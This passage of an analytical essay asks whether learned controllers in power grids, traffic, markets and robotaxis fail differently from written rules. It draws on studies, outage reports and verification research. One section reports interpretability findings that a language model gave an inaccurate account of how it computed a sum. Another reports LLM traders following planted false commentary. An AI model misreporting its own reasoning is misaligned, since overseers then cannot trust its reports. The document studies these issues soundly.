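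The French grid operator RTE started a series of competitions, Learning to Run a Power Network, to see whether trained controllers could do this. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that entrants trained their controllers on a simulated grid because they could not use trial and error on a real one. The first competition, in 2019, used a 14-substation network. The winner used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network makes the estimates. In 2020 the organisers moved to a 118-substation network and also let the controllers change generator output.

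The organisers' paper, *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), reports that controlling the grid's connections in real time is possible, especially with reinforcement learning, but that an "important gap to optimality" remained. Showing that such control is possible is not enough to support the third view, because a controller can keep a simulated grid running and still do no better than a good written rule.

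*Learning to Run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) discusses nine scenarios in which controllers lost the grid before the end, all from the part of the competition that tested robustness. Four looked difficult but solvable by changing connections alone. Three also needed changes in generation. The last two looked nearly impossible without measures that the competition did not offer, such as load shedding and voltage control. A better controller could therefore probably have saved the grid in about seven of the nine.

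Another part of the competition tested whether controllers could adapt to different mixes of generation. Three scenarios began with so many overloaded lines that no controller could have saved the grid. In others, which were hard but possible, a large amount of renewable power had to flow out of one substation. The organisers could separate the impossible scenarios from the hard ones only after the event, and they had to rely on judgement because nobody knew the best possible result. A count of failures would therefore be a poor measure of a controller's mistakes.

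The limited set of actions also restricts what researchers can learn about cascades from these competitions. A controller trained without any way to control voltage could not have learned to stop the Iberian blackout, however well it rerouted power.

For the fourth competition, in 2022, the organisers added batteries and a large share of renewable energy. They also gave entrants a working controller to build on, which combined written rules with a trained agent. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) reports that this controller performed quite well, and that random mixtures of several trained agents were a promising way to improve it. Combining rules and learning makes sense on this task because some decisions have a known good answer, such as reconnecting a line that is ready to return to service, and a written rule can make them reliably. The trained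 agent can then handle strained conditions, where there are too many options for a rule to cover. This division also keeps the agent from disturbing a grid that is running well.

### Sixty accident reports

Trials and competitions mostly show controllers in planned conditions. *Risk Perception in Complex Systems* (Wen, Sajid and Arunthavanathan, 2025) compares real accidents, using 30 US Chemical Safety Board reports on industrial plants with conventional process control and no AI, and 30 National Transportation Safety Board reports on vehicles with partial to high automation. The researchers used a customised version of ChatGPT, developed on ten other reports, to extract the same items from each report, including what triggered the accident, how the system detected it and whether people's actions helped. Wen checked the output against the original reports and the other two reviewed the results,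 but the three did not code the reports independently.

Trouble in the plants usually started inside the system, with worn equipment, drifting instruments or chemical reactions, while trouble in the vehicles usually came from outside. Pedestrians or cyclists triggered ten of the vehicle cases, and the unpredictable behaviour of other vehicles triggered seven. In five, the vehicle's sensing system missed or misread something. This difference between plants and vehicles is weak evidence about learning, because a car that followed written rules would also encounter pedestrians. A fair comparison would need both kinds of control on the same roads.

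The human problems were more alike. Converted from percentages to numbers of reports, the main types of failure were:

| Type of failure | Process control | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in procedure or operation | 8 | 6 |
| Over-reliance on automation | 6 | 9 |
| Passive monitoring | 5 | 11 |
| Confusion about what the automation was doing | 4 | 3 |
| Missed or late maintenance | 7 | 1 |

Human intervention fully succeeded in only two of the plant accidents and four of the vehicle accidents. With 30 reports in each group, chance could easily produce that difference. Both figures are low partly because an operator who steps in early enough usually prevents the accident, which leaves no report to include in the sample.

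Another weakness is how the study groups the plant accidents. Wen and colleagues use as their worked example a 2019 explosion that killed four employees after an operator added the wrong chemical to a tank. The plant had no working gas detector, and workers noticed the danger themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the study's statement that all 30 plant reports referred to rule-based detection. At least one of its examples of process control mainly concerns a lack of automatic control.

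The study still raises a difficulty for the third view. Even if a learned controller handles ordinary disturbances better than a rule does, someone may have to take over when it fails, and people who only monitor a machine are often slow to do so. In the eight-car test, a driver had to take over when the disturbance was at its largest, because the cruise control had reached its lower speed limit. Wen and colleagues' recommendations again combine the two kinds of control. Vehicles would have deterministic fallback logic for conditions that learned software handles badly, and plants would adopt predictive monitoring with several kinds of sensor.

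### Shared goals and rare events

In Nashville and in the grid competitions, the controllers worked towards a common goal. The traffic researchers wanted to save fuel for everyone, and each competitor's controller ran a whole simulated network. Few markets or road systems have a single owner who can set such a goal. To smooth traffic, a controlled car may have to leave a longer gap or slow down early, while much of the benefit goes to the drivers behind. A manufacturer that trained a controller only for its buyers' comfort could reproduce the instability of the 2018 models. Stability can also benefit the wrong people, as it did with Calvano's pricing programs.

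A regulator could deal with part of this by requiring string stability in every car, regardless of who makes it or how its controller works. Gunter and colleagues tested for it on the road without access to any code, and the same test would work on a learned controller. If the controller kept learning after it was sold, the regulator would have to repeat the test.

Rare events are harder to test for. A five-day trial has about a 95% chance of missing a fault that appears on one day in a hundred. Training on short pieces of four journeys is also unlikely to include one. A controller could therefore smooth the waves that occur every morning and still behave badly in a situation that arises once a year. The Go program KataGo similarly played badly against an unusual attack.

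The design of the Nashville trial could also have spread an error. The 97 cars used the same type of learned controller and took their targets from one server. Each car's speed limits moved with its recent speed, so it could slow down in steps to a setting as low as 20 mph without breaking them. If the server had sent targets much too low, every car could have slowed at once while staying within its limits.

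## Whether separate learned systems fail together

The Nashville cars depended on one server, but most infrastructure has many owners, who buy or build their controllers separately. If those controllers make errors at different times, the errors largely cancel, and a market or road network can tolerate fairly poor controllers. Adding more controllers helps much less if their errors are correlated, meaning they tend to occur together.

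### Why adding systems may not help

Suppose that N systems each act with some error, as when a trading program buys a little more or less than it should. Let σ² be the variance of one system's error, a measure of its typical size. Let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two systems, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The average of all N errors then has the variance

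Var = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding systems shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. With σ² set to 1, the formula gives:

| Number of systems (N) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.208 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.201 | 1 |

Even a modest correlation between systems' errors removes most of the benefit of using many systems. At ρ = 0.2, averaging a thousand systems reduces error no more than averaging five independent ones.

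Copies of one written rule that receive the same measurements make identical errors, so their ρ is already 1. A fleet of identical neural networks is no worse in this respect than a fleet of identical thermostats. A fleet of identical language models may even be slightly better, because copies with the same instructions sometimes act differently, as they did in Anand and colleagues' simulated fund. Evidence that learning brings a new kind of shared failure therefore has to come from systems that different people built separately.

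### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers have long hoped that separately written programs would fail at different times. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, all the versions run together, and the system acts on the majority answer. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million. The Airbus A310 used a pair of separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much.

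Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After every program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

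Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If the programs failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, roughly ten times as many, and eight programs failed at once on two inputs.

The programmers made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round their numbers. More than one checked for only one of the two arrangements in which three points lie on a straight line. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on every input that the second failed on. The common faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching does not explain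 them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

The experiment covered a single problem, and none of the programs was much longer than 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson conclude only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify that assumption for the most critical systems, where the required failure rate is extremely low.

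Separately written rules can also fail together. Correlated failures in separate learned systems would therefore differ from those in rule-based systems only in how often they happen, unless the correlation were much stronger or had a different source.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models from different companies are separate in roughly the way the students' programs were, except that their training data overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how similar their errors are. They used the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard, and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions on Hugging Face's public leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

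On Helm, the average pair of models gave the same answer to 60% of the questions they both got wrong, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% at random. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, so a buyer who picked those two for variety would have gained almost none. Kim and colleagues know of no published link between the two models.

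More accurate models tended to agree more when both were wrong, even if different companies had made them. In Kim and colleagues' statistical fit for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong. The figure rises to about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate, while a shared maker adds only 2 percentage points. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the same gain in accuracy adds about 5 points, a shared maker about 7 and a shared architecture about 8. In both sets of data, buying from a second supplier removes only part of the correlation.

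These figures count only questions on which both models were already wrong, so they don't measure how often models fail on the same question. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gives some evidence on that. All 37 models it examined got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. On some of those 160, every model chose the same wrong option, while on others their choices were close to random.

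Shared errors also make it less useful to ask several models and take the majority answer. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested majority voting among 15 models on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. When models erred, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

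This is good evidence that language models' errors are not independent, but weaker evidence that learning is the reason. A question with one tempting wrong option would mislead many people too, so random choice is a weak baseline. An error in the answer key would also make correct answers look like a shared mistake. A better test would make the same measurement on people or on separately written programs. Kim and colleagues cite one comparison with people, by Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' responses on creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. It is unknown whether this carries over to operating a power grid or a trading desk.

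### When each gains and all lose

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that used language models to screen applicants for the same job, with each firm interviewing its top quarter. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a language model picked at random from a varied set, about 20% got no interview. Good recruiters working separately would presumably also have rejected some of those applicants as unsuitable, so not all of the difference is due to error.

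Sharing an algorithm can do harm even when the algorithm is better than what it replaces and nothing unusual happens. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved this for two firms that each hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. The recruiters' rankings are independent, while the algorithm gives both firms the same, more accurate ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

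A small example shows how this can go wrong. Let three candidates be worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. The rankings follow a standard model of noisy ranking, the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.5 for the recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm, a recruiter puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. A firm can then expect to hire someone of the following value:

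| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, each gets 61.8, less than the 62.1 each would get if they used separate recruiters. When both rely on one list, the second firm to hire has to take that list's next choice. With separate rankings, it gets a new ranking of the remaining candidates, which may correct a mistake in the first.

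The loss in this example is only about 0.5%. Robert Kleinberg (not the Kleinberg of the 2021 paper), Sinanaj and Tardos prove a limit on the loss in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026). In a more general version of the model, with any number of firms, the best possible arrangement is worth at most twice what the firms get by each choosing for itself. The proof requires that every source of advice be more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If a source can violate this condition without limit, the loss has no limit either. The bound therefore holds for sources that are noisy but sound, and weakens for sources with a systematic bias, which is the case that matters in a crisis.

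Neither proof requires the shared algorithm to be a learned one. A credit-scoring formula would have the same effect if every bank used it. Learning matters here mainly because it can make one algorithm accurate enough that every firm has a reason to adopt it.

### Seven models and a simulated market

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of the variance formula on learned systems, in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the price's recent trend and volatility, and analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers. They then removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap, since such trades push the price towards its true value. Finally, they measured how strongly the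 remaining parts were correlated for each of the 21 possible pairs of models.

Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated. Capability means scores on two general measures of language models, neither of which tests trading. A pair's capability and whether its two models had the same maker together accounted for 48% of the variation in correlation using one measure and 58% using the other. Having the same maker made no statistically significant difference.

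The remaining part of a single model's trading had a variance of 0.021. According to the formula, averaging any number of such models could not reduce it below 0.010. That implies a ρ of about 0.48, so averaging an unlimited number of these models would cancel errors about as well as averaging two independent ones.

There are two reasons to read this result cautiously. First, each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the statistical tests probably overstate the certainty. Second, Ross and colleagues' measure captures more than error, because it still includes the models' responses to differences in trend, volatility and analysts' views between scenarios. Two traders who respond sensibly to a falling price would be correlated on this measure, and so would two written rules for following trends. Weaker models may be less correlated only because they answer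 more erratically.

Ross and colleagues next put models into a simulated market for one asset. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through, and fell to 90 after another third. The other participants were a market maker, which quoted prices at a fixed spread, and noise traders, which bought and sold at random. As language models replaced noise traders, the price followed the true value more closely for all three models tested. With no noise traders left, the average gap between price and value was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it responded least strongly to a given gap. Agreement among traders helped in this market because their shared view was correct.

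In the last experiment, every trader read eight pieces of market commentary in every round. When the commentary was generic and pointed in different directions, the language models still did better than noise traders. In the other version, all eight pieces claimed that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30% too high, and told traders to use a lower figure. The more language models there were, the further the price moved from the asset's true value. When they were the only traders, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times what noise traders alone produced. The share of the models' orders that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100% with the generic commentary to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet with the misleading commentary.

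Much of this follows from how the experiment was set up. If the displayed value is 120 and a trader believes it is 25 to 30% too high, the trader will aim for a price of about 92 to 96. The commentary told the models to do that, so the experiment tested whether they would follow false advice more than whether they would reason their way to a shared mistake. Ross and colleagues also ran each condition only three times, and five times in the earlier market experiment. Noise traders are a weak baseline because they ignore value. A more informative baseline would have been a written rule such as "buy below the displayed value and sell above it". That rule would have tracked the price well in the first market and, because it ignores commentary, would not have been affected by it in the second.

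Each simulated market also contained copies of only one language model. Ross and colleagues measured the correlation between separately built models in the 64 scenarios, but they measured the damage in markets full of copies, which would be expected to behave alike. They have not yet shown that seven different models trading together would do similar damage. Their mathematics suggests that mixing models would help only partly. They divide each model's remaining behaviour into a part shared by models of one family, a part shared by all the traders because of their circumstances, and a part unique to that model. Mixing families reduces the effect of the first part but not the second, which includes the influence of whatever all the traders have just read.

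Traders that follow written rules can also share circumstances, as Danielsson and Uthemann's point about common data vendors implies. But the experiment shows that language models differ in one way, since ordinary text can change how they trade. A false story can reach models from every supplier on the same day, but it would not affect a rule that takes only prices. This new way for an error to spread comes from the ability to read, so a frozen neural network that took only prices would not have it.

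### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, and Fortune (2025) describes videos of other drivers swerving around them. The case shows how a shared disturbance can overwhelm a defence that works well when cars get into difficulty one at a time, but it can't show whether separately trained systems fail together, because all the robotaxis belonged to one operator.

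Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up. Waymo's filing to California's utilities regulator (2026) adds that a car that asks for confirmation waits for an answer. Requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 pm, several hours after the first signals failed, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

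The learned parts of the system seem to have worked fairly well. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) credit machine learning with advances in how robotaxis detect objects, predict movements and plan a path in *When Stopping Fails*, a survey of robotaxi incidents. In most cases Waymo's cars recognised the dark signals and crossed. The failure came from a human-written instruction to ask for confirmation and then wait, and from the limited number of people available to answer. Waymo had introduced the confirmation procedure as a precaution when its service was new and much smaller. It has not disclosed whether a written threshold or a learned estimate of uncertainty triggered each request, so learning may have contributed to the number of requests.

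The procedure could work for years and then fail in an evening because a team large enough for independent problems can be overwhelmed when many cars need help at once. Suppose that each of 800 cars needs help 1% of the time. On average eight need it at once, and if their problems are independent, more than 20 almost never do, so a small team is enough. In a blackout the problems are correlated, and hundreds of cars may need help within minutes. If staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 30 arrive, the queue grows by ten a minute, and after half an hour a car that has just stopped must wait 15 minutes. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that poor handling of such a queue could make the delays spiral. He also points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each car as independent.

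Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more when the car needed outside help to continue. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove itself away. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo cautions that not all the stops were at dark signals, since some were due to congestion or other drivers. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, objects that the company left out the number of requests, the response times and the number of cars stuck at dark junctions.

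The city's transport planning agency, SFCTA, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. It also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure is probably the number of stops, not cars. Waymo's phone line for emergency services was also overloaded. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers called the line 31 times, and emergency staff waited 53 minutes for an answer in at least one case.

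A fleet run entirely on written rules could have jammed in the same way if it had the same instruction to ask and wait. The failure resembles the backlog of lease renewals in the AWS outage. Waymo's remedies are also familiar. It has added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole district as blacked out so that cars there ask less often.

Evidence on whether separately trained systems fail together would have to come from another company's cars at the same junctions. The regulator asked whether other companies had similar stoppages, but Waymo did not answer that question in its reply. Two likely rivals, Zoox and Tesla, had not yet started commercial driverless service in the city, according to the taxi drivers' filing.

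## Whether people can find the cause of a failure and correct it

Errors that many systems share do less damage if engineers can find the cause and remove it everywhere. Opacity, the difficulty of predicting or explaining what a system will do, makes this harder. Cecchetti and colleagues linked the difficulty of monitoring AI systems to all five sources of financial crises they considered. Opacity can create three separate problems for engineers, who may be unable to foresee a failure, to find its cause afterwards, or to correct it without causing another.

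*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice if it is too large, or changes too fast, for anyone to review, and opaque in principle if nobody is in a position to understand it. Wood and Rebera think nearly all systems trained on large data sets are opaque in both ways, and that AI built from explicit symbols and rules is generally transparent. Two large failures of ordinary software suggest that written rules are transparent only when there are few of them.

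### The alarm fault of 2003

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. It began in Ohio, where three high-voltage lines run by the utility FirstEnergy touched overgrown trees and disconnected between 3:05 and 3:42 pm, though none was overloaded. Operators normally learn of such events from an alarm program, but FirstEnergy's had stopped working shortly after 2:14 pm, and the utility had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report, *August 14th Blackout*, describes what followed.

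The program had stalled while handling one alarm, and new data piled up behind it. At 2:41 pm the server running it failed. The system automatically moved the program, still stalled, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 3:08 pm, and the start-up checks showed that every program was running, including the alarm program, which was still frozen. The technicians didn't ask the control room whether alarms had come back, and they learned of the problem only at 3:42 pm, after the third line had gone out of service. Meanwhile, the operators had discounted phone calls from neighbouring grid companies because their screens showed nothing wrong.

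Finding the fault took about eight weeks, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). Half a dozen people at GE Energy, which made the software, searched about a million lines of alarm code with FirstEnergy and outside consultants. They reproduced the failure only after they slowed the program with deliberate delays. The cause was a race condition, as in the AWS outage. Two processes could write to the same data at once if their timing aligned to within milliseconds. This corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

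A GE manager, Mike Unum, told The Register that the software had run for over three million hours without this fault appearing, and he doubted that more testing would have found it. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, thought that developers were neglecting known methods for building reliable software. If such failures occur at random and at a constant rate, three million hours without one is still consistent, at the usual 95% level, with one failure per million hours. GE had more than 100 customers for the software, and 100 systems running all year accumulate 876,000 hours, so the record couldn't rule out nearly one failure a year among them.

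Once engineers had found the fault, correcting it was simple. GE sent the same patch to every customer.

People still disagreed about what had caused the blackout. GE Energy (2004) objected to reports that blamed its software, arguing that operators had access to accurate information throughout. The rest of the system did keep collecting valid measurements. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of the industry's reliability body, traces the causes to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, and rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed". The faulty code fully explained why the alarms stopped, but only partly explained the blackout.

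### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare runs a network that carries and protects traffic for many websites. On 18 November 2025, visitors to those sites got error pages for about three hours. One of Cloudflare's tools uses a trained model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or an automated program (a bot). Every few minutes, the company sends its whole network a new file listing the traits the model uses, which are called features.

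Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions, which made one query return duplicate rows because the query did not specify a database. The model normally used about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed its feature file past 200. The software that loaded the file had a fixed limit of 200 so that it could reserve memory in advance, and it crashed when the file exceeded that limit. The failure came from the query, the limit and the lack of an instruction for handling a larger file, all in code that people had written, and not from an error by the trained model.

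At first only part of the database had received the change, so good and bad files alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to fail at the same time. These symptoms led some engineers to wrongly suspect an attack on both. The engineers began to investigate at 11:32 UTC, had identified the file as the trigger by 13:37, and distributed an older copy at 14:30. The search took about two hours, compared with eight weeks for the alarm fault of 2003, probably in part because the fault kept recurring while they watched. The 2003 fault had happened once and left little to observe.

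The engineers ended the outage by replacing the file, without changing the code that had crashed. The replacement caused a smaller failure, in which a backlog of login attempts overloaded the customers' control panel until about 15:30. Cloudflare plans to check the files it generates as strictly as it checks files from users, and to add more switches that turn a feature off across the whole network.

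Some customers were still on an older version of the software, which did not crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. Sites with rules to block bots would have turned away many real visitors. Learned controllers more often fail this way, by continuing to run and producing a wrong output, which is harder to notice than a crash.

### Models that pass the same tests

Engineers foresaw neither of these failures, so poor foresight is not unique to learned controllers. But learned controllers have a version of the problem called underspecification, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues describe in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data similar to the training data but rely on different patterns.

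Suppose that in all the training data for a traffic controller, roads are busy by day and quiet at night. One controller might learn to respond to the number of cars and another to the amount of daylight. Both would get the same score on any test drawn from those data, so the score gives no reason to prefer either, but they would behave differently on the first busy night.

D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed only in the random numbers used to start or order their training. The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy differed much more on blurred or pixelated versions. The researchers found a similar spread among networks that examine pictures of the retina, when the pictures came from a type of camera missing from the training data. According to the National Academies, models trained on scans from particular MRI machines lose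 accuracy on scans from others. Distribution shift explains that loss. Because of underspecification, two models with equal test scores may lose very different amounts of accuracy, and the buyer can't tell in advance which one is better.

Written programs can have the same problem. Each program in Knight and Leveson's experiment had passed its own set of 200 random tests, but some later proved much less reliable than others. In both cases, the remedy is to test under unusual conditions, which works only for the conditions someone thinks to test.

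### Proving what a small network will do

Verification covers every input in a chosen range, while testing tries only some. The best-known example of verifying neural networks is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers calculated advice for a very large number of situations and stored it in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, a lot for an aircraft's computer. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to approximate the table. Each network has about 13,000 adjustable numbers, or parameters, so at four bytes each, all 45 networks fit into about 2.3 megabytes.

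Each network takes five measurements of the positions, courses and speeds of the two aircraft, scores five possible pieces of advice, and gives the one with the lowest score. One of these is "clear of conflict", meaning that the aircraft need not turn. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved, among other things, that the networks never give this advice when the other aircraft is close enough and on a collision course. The paper's solver searches for a counterexample, which would be an input in the dangerous range for which the network does advise "clear of conflict". If it finds one, engineers can replay it. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in the range.

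A network with only two inner nodes shows how this works. Each node passes on its total if the total is positive and passes on zero otherwise. Let *d* be the distance to another aircraft in kilometres, and let the network calculate

*a* = max(0, 4 − *d*), *b* = max(0, 2 − *d*), score = *a* − 2*b*.

A score of 1 or more triggers a warning, and the network should warn at every distance from 0 to 3 km. Tests at 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 km all pass. A solver instead divides the problem according to whether each node is on (positive) or off (zero). Node *a* is on at every distance in the range, so only *b* needs dividing:

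- With *b* off, *d* is between 2 and 3 and the score is 4 − *d*, which is never below 1. This proves the property for that range.
- With *b* on, *d* is below 2 and the score is (4 − *d*) − 2(2 − *d*), which simplifies to *d*. At 0.5 km the score is 0.5, so there is no warning.

The network therefore fails to warn of the nearest aircraft, although it passed four sensible tests.

Each case is easy because it contains only straight-line equations, but the number of cases can double with every node. An ACAS Xu network has 300 nodes, so there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues avoid most of them by starting without fixing the nodes and dividing the problem only where they must. At many nodes, like *a* in the example, they never need to divide it. Even so, some of the early proofs took days and others never finished.

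Methods have improved since then. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on a contest that allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu problems. The contest also included much larger networks:

| Task | Parameters per network | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that a controlled machine stays safe | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
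| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Predicting power flows in a grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 |
| Classifying photographs | up to 138 million | up to about 150,000 |

The contest included networks of these sizes, but their inclusion doesn't mean that anyone proved them safe. In the main part of the contest, the winning program settled 2,575 problems, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. Three of the seven programs gave some answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, so the verification software needs checking too.

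Proofs tend to cover less as networks grow. The test for the smallest controllers in the table covers their entire range of operating conditions, but the test for the large photograph classifier checks only whether small changes to one particular picture can change its answer. The contest also included transformers, the design behind most large language models, but the researchers who entered them had cut them down to two or three layers because full-sized ones are so hard to verify. The language models that companies use as agents typically have billions of parameters, far more than any network in the contest.

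Someone also has to write down the property. It is easy to express "close and on a collision course" as ranges of five measurements, but nobody knows how to express "a pedestrian is crossing" as ranges of pixel values. The grid problems are more promising for infrastructure because engineers already have the properties as numbers, such as the maximum power on a line or the permitted range of voltage. But the neural networks in these problems predict a good way to run the grid, and a correct prediction does not guarantee that the grid will respond as expected.

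The proofs also qualify Wood and Rebera's claim about opacity in principle. Nobody can read a policy from the 13,000 parameters of an ACAS Xu network, yet people can know for certain that it will not do one particular dangerous thing. No one had such a guarantee about the alarm code in 2003, although every line of it was readable. Learned and written control therefore differ in degree in how well people can foresee failures. The controller's size and whether there is a clear property to prove matter at least as much as whether it was learned.

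### Explaining one decision

Reproducing a failure after an accident can be easier with a frozen network than it was in 2003, because the network is a fixed calculation. If the controller saved its inputs, investigators can run them again and change one at a time to see which made the difference. They would not need weeks to recreate a timing fault inside the network, though the ordinary software around it can still contain one.

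Some failures are hard to reproduce. A controller that keeps learning will have changed since the accident, so investigators need a copy of its parameters from the time of the accident. An LLM agent may choose differently when it gets the same input twice. Even a network whose parameters are fixed can give slightly different results on different machines. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that made a network violate a specified property on one type of hardware but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently.

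Reproducing a decision shows what happened but doesn't fully explain it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. According to the National Academies, the official finding was that the car's vision system had switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking. This finding is useful because it identifies the part that failed and suggests a rule that engineers could add, such as braking for any object in the car's path. But it doesn't explain why the vision system's network failed to recognise her. To learn that, investigators would have to trace the decision through the network itself.

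Interpretability research attempts this tracing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, arrived at particular answers. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation, then changed individual parts of the original to check whether its output changed as the approximation predicted. They found that the model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the 1.

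An LLM agent's own account of why it placed an order may therefore be wrong, and investigators should not treat it like a log file. Lindsey and colleagues' tracing is better evidence, but they report that it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even their successful cases capture only part of what the model does. An investigator explaining a specific accident cannot switch to another prompt if the method fails on the one involved.

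Some faults in old software have no doubt gone unexplained too, but a successful search through code ends at an instruction that other engineers can read and agree is wrong. Tracing a network may end with a list of influences, each of which is useful in other situations. People can partly explain both kinds of system and can't completely explain either once it is large, so the two differ mostly in degree in how well people can diagnose them, and differ more in what people can do with the explanation.

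### Correcting a controller without breaking it elsewhere

Once engineers found the 2003 fault, they knew that to repair it they had to stop two processes from writing to the same data at once. They could also check which other parts of the program used those data. A network may have no faulty part to repair. In the two-node example, the missing warning at 0.5 km comes from the combination of both nodes, so engineers can't identify one number as the mistake.

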